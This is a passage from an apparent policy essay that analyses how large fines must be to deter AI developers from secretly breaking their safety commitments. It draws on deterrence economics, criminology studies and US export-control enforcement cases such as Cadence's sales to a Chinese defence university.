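The time until a violation is discovered is uncertain, so it is more realistic to use a detection rate, h, than a fixed delay such as five years. This rate is the chance per year that someone discovers a violation that is still hidden. A law usually also sets a limitation period, L, which is the number of years after a violation within which the authorities must bring a case against the developer.

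The chance that the violation is still hidden after t years is e^(−ht). If it is, the chance that someone discovers it in the next short interval, dt, is h × dt. A dollar the developer pays at that point weighs e^(−rt) today. Multiplying these together and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to L gives the discounted chance of paying:

h/(h + r) × (1 − e^(−(h + r)L))

The penalty has to exceed the gain divided by this number, so the penalty multiplier is 1 divided by it. (The discount rate here compounds continuously, which makes 10 percent slightly steeper than in the previous formula.)

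Without a limitation period, the discounted chance of paying would be h/(h + r), which is one third when h is 5 percent and r is 10 percent. Someone would eventually discover the violation, but this would take twenty years on average, and discounting over that delay reduces the penalty's expected present value by two thirds. The expression in brackets is the share of that third that remains once the limitation period is included. For L = 5 it is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 0.53. The discounted chance of paying is then about 0.176 and the multiplier about 5.7, so the penalty in the example must be at least $1.1 billion.

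The multiplier is 5.7, far below 16, because a detection rate of 5 percent per year gives a 22 percent chance of discovery within five years, rather than 10 percent, and some of those discoveries come early.

| Detection rate per year | Limitation period | Multiplier at a 10% discount rate | Multiplier at a 30% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 years | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 10 years | 3.9 | 7.2 |
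| 5% | None | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 5 years | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 10 years | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 10% | None | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With the other values in the top row unchanged, doubling either the limitation period or the detection rate raises the chance of discovery within the period from 22 to 39 percent. Doubling the detection rate lowers the multiplier more, because it adds discoveries from the first day, while a longer limitation period adds them only in years six to ten, when a fine deters much less. At a 10 percent discount rate, the multiplier falls to 3.2 with the higher detection rate and to 3.9 with the longer period.

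The difference is much larger for an impatient company. At a 30 percent discount rate, a dollar paid between years five and ten is worth only 5 to 22 cents to the company at the time of the violation. Doubling the limitation period lowers the multiplier only from 8.5 to 7.2, and abolishing the limit lowers it to 7.0. Doubling the detection rate instead lowers it to 4.6. A ten-year limitation period, which BIS has requested for export controls, would therefore do little to deter impatient companies, which are the hardest to deter.

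*Efficient Time Bars* (Listokin, 2002) gives an economic reason for limitation periods. Potential criminals tend to discount the future faster than society does, so punishing them long after the crime deters almost nobody and can cost a lot. This argument is weaker for companies that pay fines than for people who go to prison, because a fine transfers money to the government while imprisonment spends it. A late fine may deter little, but it is cheap to collect once the authorities have proved their case.

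### Could interest on the fine make up for the delay?

Listokin (2007) proposes increasing punishments the more time has passed since the crime. For fines, this would work like the interest that courts add to civil awards for the period before judgment. If the interest rate equaled the developer's discount rate, delay would no longer make the fine lighter, and r would disappear from the formula. At a detection rate of 5 percent, the multiplier would be 4.5 with a five-year limitation period and 2.5 with a ten-year one.

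Interest thus makes a longer limitation period much more useful, because fines in the later years keep their deterrent effect. But the rate is hard to set. If a court added 10 percent a year to the fine of a developer with a 30 percent discount rate, the effective discount rate would still be 20 percent. The multipliers would fall only modestly, from 8.5 and 7.2 to 7.0 and 5.4.

The European Union's ceiling of 3 percent of worldwide turnover could have a similar effect by accident. If a developer's turnover grows by 30 percent a year, the ceiling will be 3.7 times as high after five years, provided the Commission uses turnover from around the time of its decision. The fixed dollar ceilings in California, New York and Illinois don't grow with the company.

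### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that punishment follows discovery immediately, but investigations and appeals take time. This delay weakens the penalty most for companies with high discount rates. A two-year gap between discovery and payment would raise the multiplier in the top row of the table from 5.7 to 6.9 at a 10 percent discount rate, and from 8.5 to 15.4 at 30 percent.

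The multipliers in the table also assume that discovery always leads to punishment. If the authorities punish only half of the violations discovered, every multiplier doubles. This could easily happen where a framework's wording is ambiguous, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, or where only one official in a state can bring a case.

Another assumption is that the developer receives its whole gain at the start. Profits from an early launch may instead arrive over several years, as customers who signed up in the first two months renew their contracts. The developer discounts those profits too, so g should be their present value at launch, which is less than their sum.

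The result changes considerably when a violation brings in or saves money for as long as it lasts. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to constantly monitor the models it uses internally, then quietly turn the monitoring off and save $20 million a year until someone notices. Nash (1986), in *Optimal Civil Penalties*, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) working paper, shows that the penalty that just offsets such a gain is the yearly gain divided by the detection rate. At a detection rate of 5 percent, this is $400 million, or 20 years of savings.

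The discount rate does not appear in this result. An impatient developer gives less weight to distant fines, but also to distant savings, and the two effects cancel out. Nash obtains the same penalty for a company that might go out of business, because closing would end both the savings and the risk of a fine. A limitation period on a single past violation is different because it ends the risk of a fine but lets the company keep the gain.

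Impatience therefore weakens deterrence most when the gain comes early and the penalty comes late. Skipping a test to beat competitors to market closely fits this pattern.

### What is a realistic detection rate?

The best-known estimates of the chance of detection are for cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. A 1991 study by Bryant and Eckard, cited in Combe, Monnier and Legal's *Cartels*, put the chance that US authorities would detect a cartel at no more than 13 to 17 percent a year. *Cartels* applies the same method to European cases, and Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, has applied it to Spanish ones. The CNMC's *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* calls the probability of detection crucial for setting penalties that deter.

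A detection rate of 15 percent would bring the multiplier down to 2.3 with a 10 percent discount rate and a five-year limitation period. But the American estimate covers only cartels that the authorities eventually detected, so the rate for all cartels must be lower. A cartel is also easier to discover than a skipped test, because it involves several companies, any of which might confess, and overcharges customers, who may ask why.

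Nash measured how long violations had lasted in cases that the FTC brought between 1974 and 1984. The average was 3.1 years in 44 cases against companies that had broken earlier orders, about 3.75 years in 67 cases of unfair or deceptive practices, and 1.9 years for lending violations. These averages exclude violations that the agency never found.

For companies under an earlier order, the chance of discovery seemed roughly the same each year, as the formula above assumes, but for unfair or deceptive practices it rose over time. Many of those investigations began with consumer complaints, which take a while to arrive and then accumulate in the agency's files.

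A skipped safety test generates no complaints. Its detection rate might even fall over time, as the company replaces the model, deletes old records and loses the staff who remember what happened. A longer limitation period would then achieve even less than the table suggests. But former employees may feel freer to talk, so the rate could rise for a few years before it falls.

The 5 percent annual detection rate in the table is thus an assumption, and it could be too high for a well-hidden violation. At 1 percent a year, with a 10 percent discount rate and a five-year limitation period, the multiplier is 26 and the penalty in the example must exceed $5.2 billion. Uncertainty about the detection rate matters more than uncertainty about any other term in the formula, except perhaps the developer's discount rate.

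### Why might an AI developer discount heavily?

A company's discount rate depends partly on what else it could do with the money. If a developer believes that a dollar spent on computing power today will be worth $1.30 in a year, it has reason to discount a future fine at about 30 percent a year. A race for the lead strengthens this belief, because the company that is ahead may attract the customers, investors and researchers who keep it ahead. Money that arrives after the race may buy much less.

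Managers have their own reason to discount a future fine, since they may leave the company before it is paid. Suppose a manager has a 20 percent chance per year of leaving and expects to lose nothing if the company pays a fine afterward. The chance of still being there when the fine arrives shrinks each year, just as the weight of a delayed payment does, so we add the 20 percent to the discount rate in the formula. A manager who would otherwise discount at 10 percent therefore behaves like someone who discounts at 30 percent, and the right-hand column of the table applies.

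The same arithmetic applies when a developer believes, as many do, that AI will soon transform the economy and the developer's own position in it. The developer might expect to become so rich that a billion-dollar fine would hardly matter, or so important to the government that nobody would dare to impose one. It might also expect to go bankrupt, or expect Congress to replace the state laws. If it sees a 20 percent chance each year of some such change, its discount rate again rises by 20 percentage points.

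This belief could also make a developer more careful. A company that expects to be worth ten times as much in five years has more to lose from a court order that stops it from releasing models, or from a scandal that drives away its customers. The argument for heavy discounting is therefore stronger for a fixed fine than for penalties that grow with the company's success.

Direct evidence on how quickly AI developers discount delayed penalties would be hard to obtain, and the research on offenders mostly concerns individuals. *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* examines a large sample of felony arrests around offenders' eighteenth birthdays, when the law starts to treat them as adults and they face longer prison terms. A patient offender should commit fewer crimes from that day on. The response was small, which suggests that potential offenders are extremely impatient, shortsighted or both. Teenage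 offenders' behavior is a poor guide to how corporate boards behave, but the result shows that a much heavier penalty can have little effect if most of it lies far in the future.

*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* reports a laboratory experiment that varied both when people learned whether they would be punished and when the punishment took place. Deterrence did not decline steadily as the delay grew. One possible reason is that people dread a punishment while they wait for it, which would partly offset discounting. Dread is more likely to affect an executive who could be held personally liable than a company that has set aside money for fines.

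### Should the penalty depend on the gain or the harm?

Much of the economic literature compares the penalty with the harm to other people, rather than with the developer's gain as in the calculations so far. Polinsky and Shavell's survey gives the best fine for a risk-neutral offender as H/p, where H is the harm, and traces the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Craswell gives the example of a violation with a 25 percent chance of punishment, for which the penalty would be four times the harm.

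The two approaches have different aims. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that can either release a pollutant or pay to take it to a waste site. If transport would cost more than the pollution damage, society is better off if the firm pollutes and pays the penalty. A penalty based on harm allows this. A penalty that exceeds g/p for every firm would stop all of them from polluting, even those whose transport costs exceed the damage.

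Full deterrence makes sense when the harm always exceeds the offender's gain. Becker concluded that penalties should then be high enough to end all offenses, if enforcement cost nothing. Some scholars reach a similar result by not counting an offender's illicit gain as a benefit to society.

If an AI developer's early launch takes customers from a competitor, that part of its gain should also be left out, because it is largely the competitor's loss. Users do benefit from getting a better model two months sooner, and some safety tests may be of little use, so a skipped test is not always a loss to society. But a developer that has reason to think a test is useless can change its framework openly instead of skipping the test in secret.

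Basing the penalty on harm also requires knowing how much skipping the test raises the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody knows this, and the test was meant to help find out. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 billion in damage. If skipping the test raises the chance of one by 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 million, which is less than the developer's gain. With p at 10 percent, H/p would be $1 billion, half of what deterrence requires. If the added chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $1 billion and H/p is $10 billion.

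Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, make a serious argument against basing penalties on gain. They show that a penalty equal to the gain fails to deter if a court even slightly underestimates the gain. If someone gains $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950, the violation remains profitable by $50, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. With a penalty based on harm, a small error matters only when the harm is close to the gain.

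They illustrated this with a million hypothetical people whose gains and harms ranged from $1 to $100. When a court could misjudge each amount by up to $1, basing liability on the gain reduced social welfare by 32 percent, while basing it on the harm reduced welfare by less than 1 percent. Even when the court could misjudge the harm by as much as $25, basing liability on the harm reduced welfare by only 4 percent.

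These results apply poorly to AI catastrophes, where an estimate of expected harm could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The failure of gain-based penalties is also easier to fix, because a legislature can set the penalty well above the estimated minimum. A penalty of twice g/p, for example, would still deter the violation if the court had underestimated the gain by almost half. Courts will need that margin when they estimate the value of a head start.

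Setting a penalty higher than necessary does little harm if the rule is clear. As Craswell explains, a company that is sure it won't be punished if it complies has no reason to do more than comply, however large the penalty. But if the rule is vague, or courts make mistakes, even a developer that tries to obey might be punished. Too high a penalty could then make the developer overcautious, so that it delays a safe and useful model for months, for example.

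For clear duties, such as publishing a document, reporting an incident or running a promised test, the company's gain from the violation is therefore the better basis for the penalty, with a margin for error and a multiplier for the chance that the company escapes punishment. Harm is the better basis when an incident has caused damage that a court can measure, and when the law is meant to make companies weigh an activity's benefits against its costs rather than stop the activity. The multiplier still applies if the company might have escaped punishment. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) defends damages above the actual harm on the same grounds of deterrence.

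Punishing the dangerous act instead of waiting for the damage also allows a smaller fine, which the violator is more likely to be able to pay. Polinsky and Shavell's survey uses the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of causing a $10 million spill. If punishment is certain, a $1 million fine for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine after a spill. The same reasoning favors penalizing a developer for skipping a test when a catastrophe could bankrupt it.

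American law uses gains to set some penalties. The federal racketeering statute, for example, allows a fine of up to twice the gross profits from an offense. The formulas above imply that a fine of twice the gain deters a risk-neutral company only if its discounted chance of paying the fine is more than one half. With a five-year limitation period and a 10 percent discount rate, this requires a detection rate of about 19 percent a year, which is higher than the estimates for cartels.

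## Why not simply raise the penalty?

In theory, a government could use the penalty multiplier to enforce the law more cheaply, by raising fines and employing far fewer auditors. A court can order a $20 billion fine about as cheaply as a $2 billion one. If the government cut the detection probability from 10 percent to 1 percent and multiplied the fine by ten, a risk-neutral developer would face the same expected penalty.

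Becker's model points toward this policy of rare detection and enormous fines. Stigler (1974) adds in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that seizing everything an offender owns may cost little more than collecting a moderate fine. But he rejected the policy, and later research has given more reasons to doubt it.

### A company cannot pay more than it has

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such a person is judgment-proof, or unable to pay the penalty that deterrence would require. Companies can also be judgment-proof, which limits how far a government can let detection fall and make up for it with larger fines. If a developer can pay at most $5 billion, no fine can deter it from taking a $200 million gain when the detection rate is 1 percent a year, because the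 fine would have to exceed the $5.2 billion calculated earlier.

The largest developers might be able to pay a $5 billion fine, but a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million probably could not. Much of a young company's value also depends on investors' hopes for future profits, and the discovery of a serious violation could destroy that value just before the fine comes due.

The problem is worse when the law imposes penalties only after damage occurs. A developer that can pay at most $5 billion bears only a twentieth of the cost of a $100 billion catastrophe, and after a severe enough catastrophe there might be no functioning court to collect the money.

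Shavell shows that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose an accident would cost $100 million and a $2 million precaution would cut its probability from 5 percent to 2 percent. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents $3 million of expected damage. A risk-neutral company that must pay for every accident, up to the limit of its assets, will take the precaution only if it has at least $67 million to lose. Under the negligence rule, $40 million is enough, because taking the precaution removes all liability. This favors penalizing a developer for skipping a test over charging it for whatever harm its models do.

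Another remedy is to require companies to buy insurance. Companies with few assets have little reason to buy full coverage voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses they could never have paid themselves. In Shavell's example, that part is seven-tenths of the premium. If the law requires full coverage, the premium reflects the whole expected loss, and the company has to count that loss when it decides whether to go ahead.

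Insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are. Shavell describes an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of coverage for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility saves money by training them badly. Without insurance, it would at least risk its own $200 million by doing so. An AI developer's insurer would therefore need to see the actual test results before setting the premium. Because the insurer would have its own money at stake, it may be a stricter auditor than one the developer pays. But Anthropic has warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. And if a policy also paid a developer's fines for deliberate violations, it would defeat the purpose of the fines.

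A government could instead require a bond, which is money that a developer deposits in advance and forfeits if it breaks the rules. This makes collection easy, but the bond can't exceed what the developer can raise. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that similar financial requirements can also keep out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A $5 billion bond would be a minor burden for the richest developers but would shut out most of their smaller competitors.

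The most useful reply is to punish the unsafe act before it does any harm. In the earlier example of the chemical tank, a $1 million fine was enough, assuming punishment was certain. If inspectors find only one substandard tank in ten, the fine has to be $10 million. Unlike a large spill, a substandard tank goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it, so this approach replaces some of the need for huge fines with a need for inspections.

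### Equal penalties for unequal violations

Stigler's own objection was that severe penalties for minor offenses can remove marginal deterrence, which is an offender's reason to choose the lesser offense over the greater one. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. If the penalty for minor assault is death, the law gives an attacker no further reason to avoid murder.

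A very large penalty could make violations harder to detect. If the penalty for skipping the biological-weapons test were already everything the developer could pay, the developer would risk nothing more by forging the results, deleting the emails and failing to report an incident that the test might have prevented. It would probably do all three, since each makes discovery less likely.

Stigler concluded that the expected penalty should rise with the gain, so that a larger offense never brings a larger net profit. Mookherjee and Png (1994) studied this problem in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, assuming that the authorities monitor all levels of an activity at the same rate but can punish them differently. They found that for minor acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. An AI law could reserve its heaviest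 penalties for concealment and forgery, and set much smaller ones for a late document.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which leaves little room for such steps. Even a second $1 million penalty for forging a report would hardly matter beside a $200 million gain.

The chance of punishment can also rise with the seriousness of an offense, because the authorities search harder for a murderer than for a shoplifter. But Stigler pointed out that if each offense carries a 10 percent chance of conviction, someone who commits ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one conviction. This encourages offenders to act rarely and for high stakes. A developer that skips its tests for only one release in ten, when a competitor is about to launch, is harder to catch than one that skips them every time.

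### Mistakes and vague promises

Courts sometimes punish the innocent, and this weakens deterrence as well as being unjust. What deters a developer is the difference between what it expects to pay if it violates the rule and what it expects to pay if it complies. If q is the chance that a court wrongly punishes a compliant developer, the condition for deterrence becomes

F > g/(p − q)

If a developer gains $200 million by breaking a rule and violators have a 10 percent chance of being punished, the fine must exceed $2 billion to deter them. If developers that comply also have a 2 percent chance of being punished, the fine must exceed $2.5 billion, and a developer that obeys the law still has an expected loss of $50 million.

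In a laboratory experiment, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) found that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both reduced deterrence considerably. Wrongful convictions reduced it more, but the difference disappeared once the experimenters held the expected gain from crime constant. The participants seem to have responded to the expected gain rather than to a special resentment of unjust punishment.

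A larger fine can make up for the lost deterrence, but it also makes a court's mistakes more expensive. This is a particular problem for laws that enforce a company's own promises. Suppose a safety framework contains 50 specific promises, and each carries a 0.1 percent chance that a court will wrongly find a breach. The developer's expected loss from these errors is $50,000 if the fine is $1 million, but $1 billion if the fine is $20 billion. With the larger fine, its lawyers will replace the promises with a few sentences about assessing relevant risks as appropriate. The public would learn less, and auditors would have nothing definite to check.

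Legislators could avoid some of this by specifying which tests a framework must include. They could also limit the heaviest penalties to knowing violations of clear duties, or let a developer ask the regulator in advance whether its reading of a phrase is acceptable. With an early ruling in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have known whether it needed the disputed safeguards. These measures take officials' time, which offsets some of the savings that made large fines attractive.

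### Would a court impose the penalty?

Becker's calculation treats the fine and the chance of paying it as independent. But judges, juries and prosecutors may be less willing to punish when the punishment is ruinous. If doubling a fine made them punish less than half as often, the expected penalty would fall.

Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, tested this with 192 participants, each of whom played both a judge and a potential thief. The thief could steal money meant for charity, but the money could also disappear by accident, with a known probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent. The judge saw only that the money was gone and decided whether to impose a fixed fine.

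When the fine rose from the value of the stolen money to twice that value, judges became about 7.5 percentage points less likely to punish, a drop of roughly a fifth. The larger fine still reduced thefts by about 15 percentage points. The judges' reluctance depended heavily on how sure they could be of guilt. When accidents were rare, 44 percent of judges punished at either fine. When accidents happened half the time, the share fell from 45 percent to 20 percent, so a thief's expected fine went down slightly. Participants still stole less in that condition, perhaps because they didn't foresee how lenient the judges would be. When accidents were very common, few judges punished at either fine.

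A developer with no record of a test it clearly promised is like the thief when accidents are rare. A dispute about ambiguous wording is closer to the middle case, where a huge fine is most likely to make a court hesitate. Punishment in a laboratory also doesn't put anyone out of work, whereas a real prosecutor might worry about harming the developer's employees and customers, or about giving a foreign competitor the lead. Developers can foresee these worries, and a penalty won't deter them if they don't believe it will be imposed.

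### Shareholders pay, but managers decide

Suppose the manager who skips the test owns 0.1 percent of the company and collects a $2 million bonus for the early launch. With a 10 percent chance of punishment, a $2 billion fine makes the company indifferent between complying and cheating. The manager's shares gain $200,000 from the early launch and lose $200,000 on average from the fine, so the manager still comes out ahead by the full bonus on average. The fine would have to exceed $22 billion for the shareholding alone to deter the manager.

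A large fine gives shareholders a reason to write better contracts, which could solve this problem. A clawback clause lets the company take back a bonus that a manager earned through a violation, but like disgorgement, it works only when the violation is discovered. If the company discovers one violation in ten, the manager expects to return only $200,000 of the $2 million. The company can also hold the bonus for several years and pay it only after an audit. This makes the money easier to recover from a manager who has left, but only if the audit finds the violation.

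A law can also penalize managers directly. Florida's lawsuit seeks to hold Altman personally liable, and American prosecutors have long charged individuals with foreign bribery. Fines on individuals soon reach the limit of what they own. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter people who would not take enough care if they could lose only their assets, but prison is costly for society. Personal liability could also drive careful people out of jobs that involve approving releases, especially if the duties are vague. It is easiest to justify for someone who knowingly signs a false report.

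Suspending a developer's right to release models can punish even a developer with no cash to pay a fine, and the penalty grows with the value of a head start. But if the chance of punishment is 10 percent, deterring a two-month head start takes a suspension of about 20 months, before any adjustment for delay. A suspension that long would hurt innocent customers, and a court might hesitate to order it. A shorter suspension that lasts until the developer has run the missing test would remove the danger, though it would deter less.

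### Is certainty a better deterrent than severity?

Criminologists have long compared more certain punishment with harsher punishment, mostly for street crime, and they usually conclude that certainty deters more. This counts against relying on enormous fines to make up for rare detection. Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important influence on behavior, followed by its speed and then its severity. Durlauf and Nagin found very substantial evidence that certainty deters, but little evidence that harsher punishment deters much more than existing punishment does.

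Nagin's *Deterrence* attributes the deterrent effect to the certainty of being caught, as distinct from what happens afterward, and relies on five studies of imprisonment. In one experiment, the imminent threat of even a short stay in jail gave people who owed court-ordered fines a powerful reason to pay. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with a very long sentence for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of a comparable group with one such conviction. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. The other two studies used arrests around eighteenth birthdays to show that the harsher penalties that begin at adulthood have little effect on young offenders.

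Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence deters crime, while lengthening an already long one has little effect. Getting caught may matter so much partly because people can lose their jobs and their friends' respect when they are arrested, whatever sentence follows.

Some of this carries over to companies. A developer that secretly skipped a safety test could lose customers and staff once the news came out, before any court imposed a fine. But NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* points out that the best research concerns individuals who commit street crime and violence, and that even this research is largely inconclusive about whether punishment deters. Prison also differs from a fine. If a sentence grows from ten years to twenty, the extra years begin a decade later, so an impatient offender hardly counts them when deciding whether to commit the crime, whereas a company pays all of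 a larger fine at about the same time as it would have paid a smaller one.

Nagin's conclusion about long sentences also doesn't justify keeping AI penalties at their current level. A $1 million fine is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, and an increase is most likely to matter when the existing penalty is mild.

### What do studies of corporate crime show?

The most comprehensive review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), found 265 eligible studies on matters from pollution to price-fixing, though many lacked the data to calculate an effect. It grouped the rest by type of intervention and by whether they covered individuals, companies or regions, and calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed toward deterrence, but only four of those were statistically significant.

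The table gives their results for studies that measured correlations at a single point in time. A positive number means that more enforcement went with less crime.

| Intervention | Offenders studied | Estimates | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, such as fines or prosecution | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punishment, such as fines or prosecution | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
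| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Individuals | 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several interventions combined | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several interventions combined | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in offending. Punishment alone had no significant average effect in any group. Inspections are the review's closest measure of certainty of detection, but the evidence on them conflicts. Eight estimates that compared groups of companies, and so used a different measure, showed a significant deterrent effect, while the 18 correlations in the table lean slightly toward more offending. Regulators may inspect the worst companies most often, which would make inspections look harmful even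 if they work.

Combined interventions did best in the 2014 review, and *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016) found the same in a later analysis of 58 studies. An AI law may therefore need to combine fines with audits, but "combined" in the 2014 review often describes how researchers measured enforcement. For example, some merged survey answers about the likelihood of prosecution and of inspection into a single score. A broader score could predict behavior better even if the policies don't reinforce each other.

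Studies with weaker designs also tended to find stronger deterrence. The review therefore gives little evidence that punishing companies more heavily is enough, but it does not show that inspections work better.

### Experiments with the same expected penalty

To compare the effects of certainty and severity fairly, a study has to hold the expected penalty constant, which is difficult outside a laboratory. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, did this with 139 students in Australia. In each of 30 rounds, they could pay to comply with a regulation, or break it and risk an inspection and a fine. Friesen varied the chance of inspection and adjusted the fine to compensate, so a student might face a 20 percent chance of a $10 fine or a 40 percent chance of a $5 one.

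Rarer, larger fines deterred more when complying cost more than the expected fine. In that case, raising the chance of inspection by one percentage point, with a correspondingly smaller fine, reduced compliance by slightly less than one percentage point. When complying cost less than the expected fine, the results were mixed. The stronger deterrence from rarer, larger fines fits Becker's theory, because 83 percent of the students had shown in an earlier task that they disliked risk.

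Friesen also describes an experiment by Block and Gerety, who gave students and prisoners the chance to fix prices. The students responded more to larger fines, and the prisoners to a higher chance of detection. Different attitudes to risk could explain this, although Block and Gerety measured those attitudes and found no difference between the groups.

Friesen argues that students are a better guide than criminals to how companies respond to regulation, since many of them will become managers. But the students knew the exact chance of inspection and learned their earnings within 90 minutes, while a developer has to guess the chance and may wait years for the penalty. The students also could not go bankrupt. A company that already stands to lose everything it owns has no reason to fear a larger fine, however much it dislikes risk, but it still has reason to fear a higher chance of being fined.

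If a developer can pay $5 billion, legislators could raise California's present ceiling on fines 5,000-fold before larger fines stopped adding to deterrence, provided that courts were willing to impose them. Even at that level, a violation worth $200 million with a detection rate of 1 percent a year would remain profitable until the authorities became better at finding it.

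## What does the enforcement of export controls show?

Export controls are a practical test of these calculations, because the maximum fine rises with the value of the illegal sale and researchers have tried to estimate how much smuggling the authorities miss. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license from BIS to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The government tightened the rules a year later and in April 2025 extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

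The controls still apply after goods leave the United States. If a company ships a restricted server to Malaysia, the buyer there needs another license to send it on to China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organizations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a license to send these organizations even American products that other customers can buy without one.

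Until recently, a Chinese company could generally use chips it could not legally import by renting them in a foreign data center. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule that covers some of this remote access, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### What can BIS do to a violator?

BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, gave Congress these figures in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). For deliberate violations, BIS can work with the Justice Department to bring criminal charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

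BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. The company then may not take part in exporting anything the regulations cover, and nobody else may export such goods to it. For a large manufacturer with customers around the world, this could be much worse than a fine. But BIS mostly uses denial orders on smaller targets. It issued 29 in fiscal 2025, all against parties that a court had already convicted.

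### How much did enforcement increase?

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in calendar year 2025, compared with about $16 million in 2024. Much of this twentyfold increase came from a few large cases. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, but they would have been about $13 million without the $95 million from one company, Cadence Design Systems. BIS completed 53 civil cases in fiscal 2025, and penalties in the 52 cases other than Cadence's averaged about $245,000.

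Enforcement was also unusually quiet in 2024. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, nearly as much as the total for all of 2025. Supply Chain Dive reports that this is still the largest penalty in BIS's history. Indictments grew less sharply, from 112 to 162, and are probably a better guide to how much more investigators did. These numbers cover much more than technology sales to China. BIS's list of convictions includes a conspiracy to distribute heroin and fentanyl, in a case that involved sending drones to Mexico.

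BIS also carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. In most of these checks, officials visit a buyer after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS handled about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, and many exports need no license, so it can check only a small fraction of shipments.

Export enforcement had $87 million to spend that year. Smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three cases that journalists uncovered, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS. Peters told Congress that export enforcement's resources are "spread thin" and that violators exploit this by diverting more goods through more complicated networks.

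Peters also pointed out that his office brings in far more than it costs. In fiscal 2025 its cases produced about $278 million in fines, forfeitures and restitution. This is a reasonable argument for a larger budget, but revenue is a poor measure of deterrence, because the office would collect very little if companies obeyed the rules for fear of being caught.

### Cadence: ten years from the first sale to the penalty

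Cadence, a California company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015, BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because of its supercomputers, which the US government believed were used to simulate nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer told employees the same day that sales to the university would need a license.

Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university through an account under another name, the Central South CAD Center. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to use that name in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Technicians installed some of the equipment on the university's campus. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, the illegal sales and loans totaled $45.3 million over five years.

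Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection in September 2020, when a change in the regulations led them to examine customers more carefully. They froze the account, but the company committed another violation by transferring the customer's software and contracts to Phytium, a chip company that some Cadence employees regarded as the same customer. Cadence did not report itself to the Justice Department. BIS demanded records in February 2021, the Justice Department followed in November 2023, and in July 2025 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

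Managers outside China could have stopped the sales much sooner. In 2016 the vice president for Asia told a senior colleague that the customer built China's Tianhe supercomputers. In April 2020 a credit manager remarked that there was "literally nothing" about the customer in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to the customer, about a third of the five-year total.

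The sales staff had a personal incentive to continue because they earned commissions, and some of them hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff. By the time Cadence paid, several of the managers and salespeople described in BIS's account had left the company.

Cadence paid about three times the value of the sales, a substantial penalty. Its shares rose 6.5 percent after it announced the settlement, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025), but this doesn't show that investors thought the penalty was light, because Cadence published its quarterly results on the same day. Investors may also have been relieved that a four-year investigation was over.

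### Applied Materials: the maximum fine for misreading a rule

Applied Materials, one of the world's largest makers of chip manufacturing equipment, received a letter from BIS on September 25, 2020, requiring it to get a license before sending certain equipment to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

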